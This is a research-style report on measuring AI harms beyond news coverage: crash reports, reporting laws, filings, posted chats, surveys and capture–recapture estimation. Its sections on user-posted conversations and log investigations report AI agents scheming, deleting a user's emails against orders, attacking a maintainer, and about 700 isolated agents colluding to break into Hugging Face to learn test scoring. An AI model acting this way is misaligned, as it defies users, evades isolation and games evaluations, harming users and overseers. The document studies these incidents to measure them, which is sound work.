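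Fact-checkers can answer that they publish their evidence. Funke's article on Yan lists 31 sources, and a sceptical reader in September 2020 could have seen that the case against manipulation rested heavily on one scientific article and on officials' statements. Publishing evidence is a strong reply to complaints about a single verdict, because anyone can examine the reasoning, but it doesn't address how fact-checkers choose which claims to check. An outlet could rate every statement fairly and still make one party look dishonest by checking mostly its wildest speakers. A count of "False" ratings by party is therefore poor evidence of which party lies more.

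Agreement between outlets is only partial evidence against bias, since fact-checkers who share a political outlook could make the same mistakes. A better test would be to give readers of different political views the published evidence without the verdict and see whether they reach the same rating. They would probably agree on many claims. For example, one of the false stories in NPR's experiment was that the French magazine Le Point had reported on thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. A reader of any party can search the magazine's archive and find no such report. Readers' politics could affect whether they rate a politician's selective statistic "Half True" or "Mostly False", but an evaluator who merges those two ratings loses little information.

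## Sources that do not depend on news coverage

If a driverless taxi rather than a delivery robot had broken the woman's wrist on an American street, its operator would have had to report the injury to the federal government within five days, even if no journalist heard about it. Court rulings, company statistics, conversations that users post online, computer logs and surveys also record harms that the press may miss. These sources have gaps too, so it helps to ask which events each one records, who could distort it and how late it arrives.

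### Crash reports

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has collected reports on crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which contains the current rules, covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving under at least some conditions. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a person supervises.

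A company named in the order has to report a crash if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The company must report within five days of learning that someone died or went to hospital, that an airbag went off, or that a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. The company reports less serious crashes of these systems the following month, generally if the damage exceeds $1,000 or the automated car hit something. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

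The order captures far more crashes than the news does. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that there will be about 5,425 reportable crashes a year with automated driving systems and 3,704 with driver assistance. About 2,810 of the crashes with automated driving systems should be serious enough for a five-day report. By comparison, the AI Incident Database's self-driving series had 75 incidents in more than ten years.

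However, the federal record still depends partly on the press. A company has "notice" of a crash when it learns of the crash from any source, including a news article or a lawsuit, and it must report the crash even if it has not checked the facts. NHTSA also reads media reports to find out whether companies have left crashes out. A federal report and a newspaper article about the same crash may therefore both come from one reporter. In 2026, some commenters on the order wanted reports to be independently verified. NHTSA refused because checking would delay the warnings and because it can investigate the cases that matter. That is sensible for a regulator looking for defects, but it means the file contains allegations that no one has investigated.

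The public file also omits details that companies claim are confidential, which can include the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. NHTSA gives the month of each crash but not the day. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe three fatal crashes found in these filings and question how much the public can learn from redacted records. Autopilot and FSD are different Tesla products, so comparing their safety requires knowing which one was on.

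Changes to reporting rules can look like changes in safety. Since June 2025, a driver-assistance crash no longer counts merely because the car needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises this change. If 1,000 crashes a year met the old rules, and 300 of them did so only because of towing, the count would fall by 30% with no improvement in the cars. NHTSA replies that minor crashes rarely lead to useful investigations. But one of its reasons for keeping the 30-second rule is that a change would make trends harder to compare, and changing the towing rule has the same effect.

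The file contains no near misses, such as a robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, because NHTSA considers them too burdensome to collect. NHTSA can still learn of such cases in other ways. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a federal inquiry into nearly 2,900 robotaxis, opened after reports of illegal passing continued despite a software fix.

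An official file may be no better evidence than a news story. In October 2026 NHTSA opened one on a claim that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four incidents, three of which are social media reports that came with the petition. The petitioner supported the claim with three links to videos. NHTSA had decided only to evaluate the claim, so a researcher who counted open files as confirmed faults would, in this case, be relying mostly on social media.

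### Reporting laws for other AI systems

Outside road traffic, the reporting duties are newer and the public sees much less.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | 106 named companies, as of May 2026 | Crashes above the thresholds | Five days, or the middle of the next month | A monthly file with redactions |
| EU AI Act | Companies behind "high-risk" systems, and developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Serious incidents" | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | No duty to publish |
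| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar group, from 2027 | Similar events | 72 hours | No duty to publish individual reports |

SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm would probably fall outside this definition. As of December 2026, the RAISE Act had not taken effect, so nobody had to report under it yet.

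The EU's definition is broader, but Mengesha and colleagues argue that it still excludes many harms that most people would call serious. The reporting duty began in August 2025 for general-purpose models and was due to begin a year later for high-risk systems. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define those systems' obligations, so these reports may remain few for some time.

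Companies may report their mistakes more frankly to an authority that keeps the reports private. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymised system for AI, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation, but want mandatory disclosure for severe incidents. One reason to publish more, given by Allmendinger and colleagues, is that injuries in US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Evaluators who need ground truth also need the reports to be published, because they cannot use unpublished reports to correct a public count.

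### Courts and financial filings

Court records can be very good evidence. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions involving AI-invented material, mostly citations of nonexistent cases. Anyone can check that a cited case does not exist. Whether AI invented it is less certain and may depend on the lawyer's admission or the judge's inference. The database misses fake citations that nobody checked and rulings that no court published. Judges who have read about the problem will also check more often, so the number of recorded cases can grow faster than the number of fake citations.

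Lawsuits over physical or psychological harm take longer to produce reliable labels. The complaint gives one side's account, and a settlement usually ends the case before a judge or jury decides what happened. Mengesha and colleagues cite a January 2026 CNN report that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to teenagers, including suicides. Courts will probably never rule on what the chatbot caused in those cases.

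Companies' filings to the US securities regulator record harm only indirectly, because they need to cover only what matters to investors. However, misleading statements in them can lead to legal liability. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with such filings, sorting both into 24 types of risk. For each incident, they checked whether the company had named that type of risk before the incident began and whether it did so in its next filing.

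| | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Named only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Named only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never named | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already named. In another incident that month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident.

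The test is lenient on the companies because it accepts general statements. Almost half of the confirmed matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Among the 845 incidents with warnings both before and after the incident, the relevant passage stayed the same in 45% of cases and changed only in unspecific ways in another 44%.

The share of incidents whose type a company never named fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The evidence fits companies adding standard warnings about AI better than it fits companies becoming more open. They began to name many types of risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, and seldom changed the wording in response to a particular incident.

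The study measures how well filings cover incidents that were already in public databases, which draw heavily on the news, so it can't show how many incidents the news missed. It also leaves out most of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, because 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company registered with the regulator. OpenAI, which was outside the sample, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

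Filings and courts also both tend to miss harms that give no individual an obvious legal claim. If an algorithm refuses someone a loan, that person may be able to sue, which gives the lender a reason to warn investors. But no individual has an obvious claim if AI-generated falsehoods make a whole country's public debate worse. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is why the filings almost never mention such harms.

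### What companies find when they look

Companies can see events that no outsider sees, but the number they find depends on how thoroughly they look. Suppose two carmakers' driver-assistance systems are each involved in 200 serious crashes a year. One carmaker learns of 190 because its cars send back data after a crash, while the other waits for owners to complain and learns of 40. A comparison of these counts would make the first carmaker's system look almost five times as dangerous.

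The next year the second maker installs transmitters and improves its software. Its cars have 160 crashes, a fifth fewer than the year before, but it learns of 152 of them, so its reported crashes nearly quadruple. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a maker with good data links may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order, and it says the programme is not designed for like-for-like comparisons between companies.

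The same problem affects chatbots. OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent comes from its own detection. If the share held in December 2025, when ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users, it would mean roughly 1.3 million people a week. No newspaper could have produced that number. But when an event is so rare, small changes in measurement have large effects, as OpenAI itself cautions. Both of these invented detectors would produce 0.15%:

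- The true share is 0.3%. The detector finds half of these users and never raises a false alarm.
- The true share is 0.1%. The detector finds 80% of these users and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else.

The second population has only a third as many people at risk. An outsider could tell the two apart by checking a random sample of conversations, including ones the detector did not flag, but the company can't publish private conversations about suicide. The company could let an independent auditor read a sample under strict confidentiality.

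A company that publishes such a figure can easily look worse than one that neither measures nor reports the problem, so an evaluator should not treat a missing figure as a low one. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Google had released no comparable number for Gemini by May 2026.

Insurers could become another source, since their customers have a financial reason to report losses. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database combining public incidents with insurers' private records. They also propose making detailed technical reports a condition of settling major claims. Most of the risk from AI agents now falls under general policies that do not mention AI, so insurers may be paying for AI failures without recording them as such. Claims records would also leave out uninsured victims and harms that cause no financial loss.

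### Conversations that users post

Some users publish what an AI system wrote to them. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched such posts on X for signs of scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users do not share. They also included related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop.

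The researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same incident.

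| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only one incident, in which an agent attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh, scored 8, and none scored 9.

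To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a version of kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their combined rating was 0.77. A combined rating is easier to agree with than one person's, so the higher score does not show that Claude is better than the experts. The small sample is a bigger problem, because a test on 52 posts cannot detect an error rate as low as 0.2%. If Claude wrongly accepted that share of the posts that passed the first screening, about 366 of the 895 (41%) would be false.

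Posts can also be faked. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider links to shared chats impossible to doctor, but many posts contained screenshots, which are easy to edit. The researchers prompted Claude to reject jokes, promotions and implausible evidence, and they looked into the background of some incidents, but they acknowledge that some reports may still be fake. They compare the method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report side effects of medicines. Nobody can vouch for every report, but a cluster of similar ones can reveal a problem worth investigating.

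The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and the number that paired AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI doesn't easily explain the whole increase. But companies released several new AI agents during those months, and the study has no count of how often people used them. Users may also have learned to post better evidence. The increase therefore doesn't show that each agent became more likely to scheme.

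The method also depends on what users choose to share. People on X are more likely than most to work in technology, and many of the incidents involve coding agents. Confidentiality rules may prevent an employee from publishing a conversation, and a less technical user may not notice anything odd. The method's main advantage is that its gaps differ from those of the press. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their incidents, probably because incidents such as a deleted folder rarely make the news. Posts can also appear within minutes, while a database entry may take months.

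It is unclear whether the worst harms found involved scheming. In one case, a coding agent deleted a live system containing two and a half years of students' submissions. The agent may have misunderstood its task rather than schemed, and a screenshot is seldom enough to tell which.

### Investigations based on logs

Logs can often show whether a person ordered an agent's action. After Shambaugh's dispute with an AI agent, the agent's owner published its instructions, which did not explicitly call for an attack like the blog post, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues. That makes it less likely that a person ordered the post. However, the owner decided what to publish, so the instructions are weaker evidence than a full log held by an independent investigator.

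METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out an investigation of that kind after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

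A reporter could have confirmed the break-in by asking either company. But the victim's systems would not show how many agents discussed the attack without joining it, or what they hoped to gain. These details affect how to count the event. An incident database would reasonably list one break-in, while a study of how often agents cooperate against their instructions would need data on all 1,200.

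The number of agents is more certain than the motive, because investigators can count messages but have to infer a motive from what the agents wrote. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its behaviour. An inquiry also depends on the company to keep complete logs and let outsiders read them. It can be fairly quick, as METR's was, but it covers only one event. To estimate how often such events happen, a researcher would need similar access to a random sample of ordinary sessions, most of which would contain nothing of interest.

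### Surveys

Researchers can survey a random sample of people about harms they have experienced, without relying on anyone to file a complaint or attract a journalist. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys, along with data from the platforms, for harms common enough to show up in a sample of the population, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, and for harms too private for most people to report, such as a bad conversation with a chatbot about self-harm.

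Suppose 5% of adults have received a harmful reply from a chatbot when they were in distress. A random survey of 2,000 adults would include about 100 of them, and its estimate of the rate would usually be within one percentage point of the truth. If the survey is anonymous, many people will disclose things they would not tell a newspaper.

Surveys measure rare events poorly. If delivery robots injure 50 people in a city of a million, a survey of 2,000 residents will probably include none of them. But if 0.5% of respondents tick the wrong box, ten will wrongly report an injury, and scaling up to the whole city gives an estimate of 5,000 injuries instead of 50.

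Respondents also have to know what happened to them. Someone turned down by a credit model may not know that AI was involved, and the victim of a deepfake may never have seen it. People who died cannot answer. Wording also matters, since many more people will say yes to "Has a chatbot ever upset you?" than to a question about encouragement to self-harm. Survey results usually take weeks or months, but repeating the same questions every year gives a trend that does not depend on the news.

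Surveys can also measure how many people use AI systems, which incident counts do not. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information, twice the share a year earlier. Another survey, from spring 2025, found that 12% of US teenagers used AI companions for emotional support. Both figures help show whether more reports of harm could simply reflect more use, though neither measures harm itself.

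### Official figures as answer keys

Forecasting questions and fact-checks can often use official statistics, sensor readings or original documents instead of news articles. For a question about crashes, NHTSA's file of crash reports is much better than a search for headlines. Questions that use the file still need careful wording. One crash can have several rows, because companies send updates and two companies may report the same event. NHTSA expects updates to about 9% of the five-day reports on driver assistance and 4% of those on automated driving systems. It is also working with companies to correct reports that confused the two technologies. A count for March can therefore change in June, after a question has resolved.

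A good question would be how many separate crashes happened in March, according to the file NHTSA publishes on a stated date. The question should allow for the delay before publication. It also needs a rule for unmatched reports, because NHTSA's identifier for matching reports of the same crash can be missing or wrong.

Revisions to official statistics can reverse the answer to a question. On 3 July 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the economy had gained 147,000 jobs in June, and on 1 August it cut the figure to 14,000. The question "Will the economy gain more than 100,000 jobs in June?" would have resolved to "Yes" on the first figure and "No" on the second. A politician who cited 147,000 in early July quoted the official figure correctly, so a fact-checker should judge the statement against the figures available that day. Anyone who wants to know what happened to employment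 should use the later figure.

Sensor readings avoid many disputes over interpretation, but someone has to decide which sensor counts, as with the two markets on New York's temperature. A vehicle's log may be the best evidence of whether its software was on, but the manufacturer usually controls the log and may have an interest in the answer. A separate source, such as the home security camera in the Spring crash, helps check the log.

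Original documents establish what someone wrote or promised. A securities filing can prove that a company warned investors about chatbots, but not that the chatbots were dangerous. Official data can mislead a fact-checker in a similar way. If a carmaker's spokesman says that federal reports of its driver-assistance crashes fell after June 2025, the data may confirm this. But the drop alone would not show that the cars became safer, because that month NHTSA stopped requiring reports of crashes in which a car merely needed towing.

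## Combining imperfect sources

Suppose a city's only records of injuries involving delivery robots are a newspaper archive and a list of complaints collected by a residents' association. Both miss most injuries, so neither can serve as a reference standard for the other. Comparing them is still useful, because the number of injuries that appear in both is a clue to how many appear in neither.

### Estimating what every list missed

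Statisticians call this method capture–recapture. Ecologists used it to estimate the size of animal populations, for example by marking the fish in one catch and checking what share of a second catch had marks.

Suppose the newspaper lists 300 incidents, the association lists 200, and 60 are on both lists. The newspaper therefore reported 60 of the association's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it also reported 30% of all incidents, its 300 reports imply a total of 1,000:

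$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{300 \times 200}{60} = 1{,}000$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of incidents on both. Together the lists contain 440 different incidents, so about 560 are on neither.

The calculation relies on three assumptions:

- The lists are independent, so being on one makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other.
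- All incidents have the same chance of getting onto a given list.
- The researcher correctly recognises which entries on the two lists describe the same incident.

Lists based on news usually break the first two assumptions, and breaking either one tends to make the estimate too low. If the association's members get some of their incidents from the newspaper, the lists might share 120 incidents instead of 60. The estimate would then be 500, half the true number.

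The same error occurs when some incidents are easier to find than others, even if nobody copies. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 incidents are dramatic and 900 are minor, and each list independently includes 90% of the dramatic ones and 10% of the minor ones. Each list has 180 incidents and they share 90, so the estimated total is only 360. Estimating the two groups separately gives the correct numbers, 100 and 900, but a researcher can do this only after working out what makes an incident easy to find.

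Missed matches make the estimated total too high. If the researcher overlooks 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the lists give different dates or street names, the estimate rises to 1,500. False entries also raise the estimate, since an injury that never happened will usually be on only one list.

*Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) shows how much dependence between sources can change an estimate. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics had used two official lists, which it assumed were independent, to estimate that police killed 7,427 people in 2003–2009 and 2011. But 26 states relied only on public media to find deaths for one of the lists, and killings that attract journalists may also be more likely to appear on the other list. Lum and Ball measured the dependence between lists of killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone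 and Syria, using at least three lists for each country. Most pairs overlapped more than independent lists would. Applying the same dependence to the American lists raised the estimate to about 10,000 deaths, and the estimated share missing from both lists from 28% to 47%.

The new total is only as reliable as the comparison between American record-keeping and records of foreign conflicts. The direction of the correction is much more certain than its size.

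### Capture–recapture for AI incidents

No one seems to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI incidents. The two obvious lists to compare, the AIID and the OECD's AIM, would be a poor choice. Mengesha and colleagues think the two probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, which would make the estimate too low. AIM also splits some incidents into several entries, which would make it too high. These errors could cancel by chance, for example if shared sources doubled the overlap from 60 to 120 and bad matching then missed half of it.

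Independent lists of incidents are scarce. Sean McGregor, the AIID's founder, expected companies and governments to build their own, but he writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that after eight years this has not happened as he had hoped. Companies fear that plaintiffs will use written records of harms in court. Governments find it politically easier to collect reports of security flaws than evidence that could make powerful companies liable.

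The scheming incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X could serve as a second list, but X users and journalists tend to report different kinds of incident. When two lists mostly cover different kinds of incident, their overlap is small and the estimated total is too high.

Researchers have used or considered the method in related fields. The political scientists Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan proposed it for estimating how many events go unreported, according to the Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News*. The most useful example for AI incidents is *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026). Zens and Sigman used a database of 1,562 fatal incidents between 2014 and 2025. Because it names the sources for each incident, they could make four lists of incidents, one for each type of source: international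 organisations, governments, charities and other non-governmental groups, and the media. Their model, which allows for dependence between the lists and for changes over time, estimates that there were between 2,200 and 2,591 incidents. That would mean the database includes 60–71% of them. Small incidents were the most likely to be missing.

A researcher could sort the AIID's reports in the same way, into news articles, court documents, company notices and social media posts. This would have the same main weakness, that one organisation compiled all the lists. If an editor finds an incident in a court filing and stops looking, the database will have no news article for it even if a newspaper covered the case. The lists would then overlap less than they should, and the estimate would be too high. Zens and Sigman assume that the compilers rarely missed a whole type of source.

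Merging databases can make it impossible to estimate how many incidents they all missed. In *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, Kolomiiets (2026) planned to make this estimate for aviation accidents but could not, because the corpus already included the two global lists needed for the comparison. For the same reason, RiskNet could not use the AIID or AIAAIC as an independent check.

An estimate that combines incomplete sources may not show that one of its assumptions has failed. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used three incomplete logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were in none of them. In a simulation, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time when each log lost records at random. When the loss was a fifth higher for actions that one of the logs could never record, the interval was hardly any wider but contained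 the true number only 19% of the time.

### Error rates without an answer key

Capture–recapture treats every entry as real, while latent-class models also allow for false reports. The true labels are unknown (hence "latent", or hidden), so these models estimate the error rates and the true number of events that best explain how often the sources agree.

In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published a version for medical tests, which needs at least two tests and two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's assumptions: the disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must work equally well in both, and the tests must err independently.

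Suppose two cities have 1,000 districts each. In both cities, a newspaper and a residents' association report whether a robot injured anyone in each district last month.

| Who reported an injury | Districts in city A | Districts in city B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 245 | 57 |
| Only the newspaper | 105 | 93 |
| Only the association | 205 | 113 |
| Neither | 445 | 737 |

The six unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each source and the true number of affected districts in each city. Each city provides four counts, but only three are independent because the four add up to 1,000. The two cities therefore provide six independent counts, just enough to find the six unknowns.

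If both sources do better than guessing, only one solution fits. The newspaper has a sensitivity of 60% and the association 80%, both have a specificity of 90%, and robots injured people in 500 districts of city A and 100 of city B. In city A, for example, both sources would correctly report the same 0.6 × 0.8 × 500 = 240 districts and wrongly report the same 0.1 × 0.1 × 500 = 5, which adds up to the 245 in the table. Someone who trusted the newspaper alone would have counted 350 districts in city A and 150 in city B.

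Now suppose the association copies the newspaper, so both report injuries in the same 350 and 150 districts. The only solution is then that both sources are perfect and the newspaper's counts are correct.

Errors can also be correlated without copying. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that medical tests may measure the same substance, or may all work better on severe cases. Similarly, a journalist and a neighbour are both more likely to notice a broken leg than a bruise. In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the results, but still worked much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect. This is a good argument for using latent class models when dependence is moderate, but not when copying is complete,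 because the model then gives the same answer as trusting the newspaper.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's 1979 method does a similar job when several people label the same items. It can start from the majority vote on each item, and then it alternates between estimating each rater's accuracy and estimating the labels until the estimates settle. The truth-discovery algorithm that Dong and colleagues tested on bookstores alternates in the same way.

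Suppose the method has found that one editor is right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The first says that an article describes an AI incident, and the others disagree. If half of all articles describe incidents, the odds that this one does are (0.95/0.05) ÷ (0.6/0.4)², or about 8.4 to 1. The article therefore has an 89% chance of describing an incident, even though most of the editors said it didn't.

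But if the two weaker editors share a misconception, they will outvote the careful one whenever it affects their answers. The method may then rate them as accurate and the careful editor as unreliable. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a real case of this among language models used as judges. On one of four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a simple majority vote, which the paper attributes to highly correlated errors. Although the judges came from seven model families, together they provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

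*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges. This can stop a group of similar judges from counting too heavily, but it cannot reveal an error that every judge shares.

### Evidence tiers and abstention

Researchers can also grade their evidence and decline to answer when it is too weak. Mengesha and colleagues use four tiers:

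| Tier | Method | Example from their paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the number from an authoritative source | Federal reports of self-driving crashes |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources | Chatbot conversations about self-harm |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition |
| 4 | Abstain | AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms |

Harm and exposure each get their own tier, and the weaker one sets the confidence in the result. For self-driving cars, the federal crash file lists 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. No single source gave the miles driven, so the totals of 57 million for 2024 and 187 million for 2025 combine industry estimates with Waymo's announcements. The rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, but confidence is only medium because the mileage data are weaker.

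The weakest step is estimating Waymo's share of all driverless miles. The figure used is the average of 49%, Waymo's share of miles in an industry estimate, and 68%, its share of crash reports, which isn't a measure of miles. Using 68% alone would still give a rate of about 7.5 for 2025, so the fall in the rate does not depend on this choice.

To reflect uncertainty in the result, they simulate possible values of harm and exposure, as they did for chatbots and self-harm, and classify each outcome. An outcome is "mitigating" if use rose while harm per use fell, and "escalating" if harm per use rose while use did not fall. If either trend is nearly flat, the outcome is "unclassifiable".

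With the published inputs, about 82% of simulated outcomes in the self-harm case would be mitigating, 14% escalating and 4% nearly flat. Mengesha and colleagues then adjust these shares for doubt about the direction of each trend. Use rose in almost every outcome, so the doubt here is about harm per use. The mitigating share exceeds the escalating share by 68 points, and they divide only this 68% between the two classes. They label the rest "unclassifiable", which gives final weights of 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable.

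The adjustment is reasonably cautious, but a reader could easily mistake 58.6% for the probability that conversations became less harmful, which is above 80% in the simulation. If the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of three instead of two, the adjusted weights would be about 49% unclassifiable and 39% mitigating.

Mengesha and colleagues abstained from drawing a conclusion in three of their five worked cases. For large financial firms, recorded data breaches fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector rose by 40%. They attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in who contributed data, so reporting it as progress would have been a mistake. Abstaining also shows regulators which data they need to collect.

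### Expert panels

Abraham and colleagues would rely more on human judgement. They propose that a panel of people who know a technology well should read the incident reports and statistics, then declare which of the six phases a type of harm has reached. Health authorities made similar declarations during the pandemic, when case counts were incomplete.

Experts can use knowledge that a count leaves out. For example, Abraham and colleagues used the locations of incidents to work out where companies had started operating.

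But they chose California's three turning points themselves instead of convening a panel, and they already knew the industry's history, so the case is an illustration rather than a blind trial. They set aside mileage data and company safety reports for the exercise, but they had analysed the state's collision figures for the same paper.

Their reasoning also assumes that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so a rise in incidents would mean more driving. A panel that started from this assumption could miss a software update that made the cars more dangerous.

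Their deepfake study shows how much can depend on judgement. Under the six-phase rules, the latest period was "Endemic Mitigated", meaning that controls were containing the harm. Abraham and colleagues chose "Endemic Unmitigated" instead, because no intervention had been shown to reduce the risk in a lasting way. Their choice is defensible, but another panel could have kept the first label, and a government might respond very differently to the two.

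A fair test would compare several expert panels with official figures that the state has not yet published. Each expert would write down a phase and the dates of any turning points before discussing them with the others. Researchers would then check whether the panels agreed with one another, and whether they predicted the official figures better than a simple rule such as "no change since last year".

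### A labelling protocol

A researcher who has to label a year's reported robot injuries could proceed as follows:

1. Record every source for each label and how the sources depend on one another. Suppose a local reporter interviewed the woman with the broken wrist, two national papers rewrote the article, and the hospital has its own notes. The record should list four sources but only two separate lines of evidence, and only one if the hospital took its account of the robot from the newspaper.
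2. Check a random sample by hand. Two people should label the same cases without seeing each other's answers or those of any system under test. The sample should include articles that the process rejected, since checking only accepted ones cannot reveal missed injuries.
3. Allow "unresolved" as a label, and give the reason. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases are unresolved and a system is right on 855 of the other 950. Its accuracy is 90% on the resolved cases and somewhere between 85.5% and 90.5% on all of them. Publishing both figures prevents the researcher from hiding hard cases by dropping them.
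4. Publish the error rates with their uncertainty, separately for each type of event and each way of producing a label. Kolomiiets checked 60 randomly chosen pairs of aviation records that software had merged and found no mistakes. The published upper limit is still 6.0%, or 205 of the 3,441 merges. Checking 300 pairs without finding a mistake would have lowered it to about 1.2%. Neither figure would apply to records that the software had joined by registration number and date, because Kolomiiets did not check any of those.
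5. Save each system's original answers and rescore them whenever a label changes. The researcher should publish the old and new scores with the dates of both versions of the labels, and say whether the ranking changed. If the hospital later finds that the woman tripped over the kerb, a system that had answered "no injury by a robot" should get its point back.
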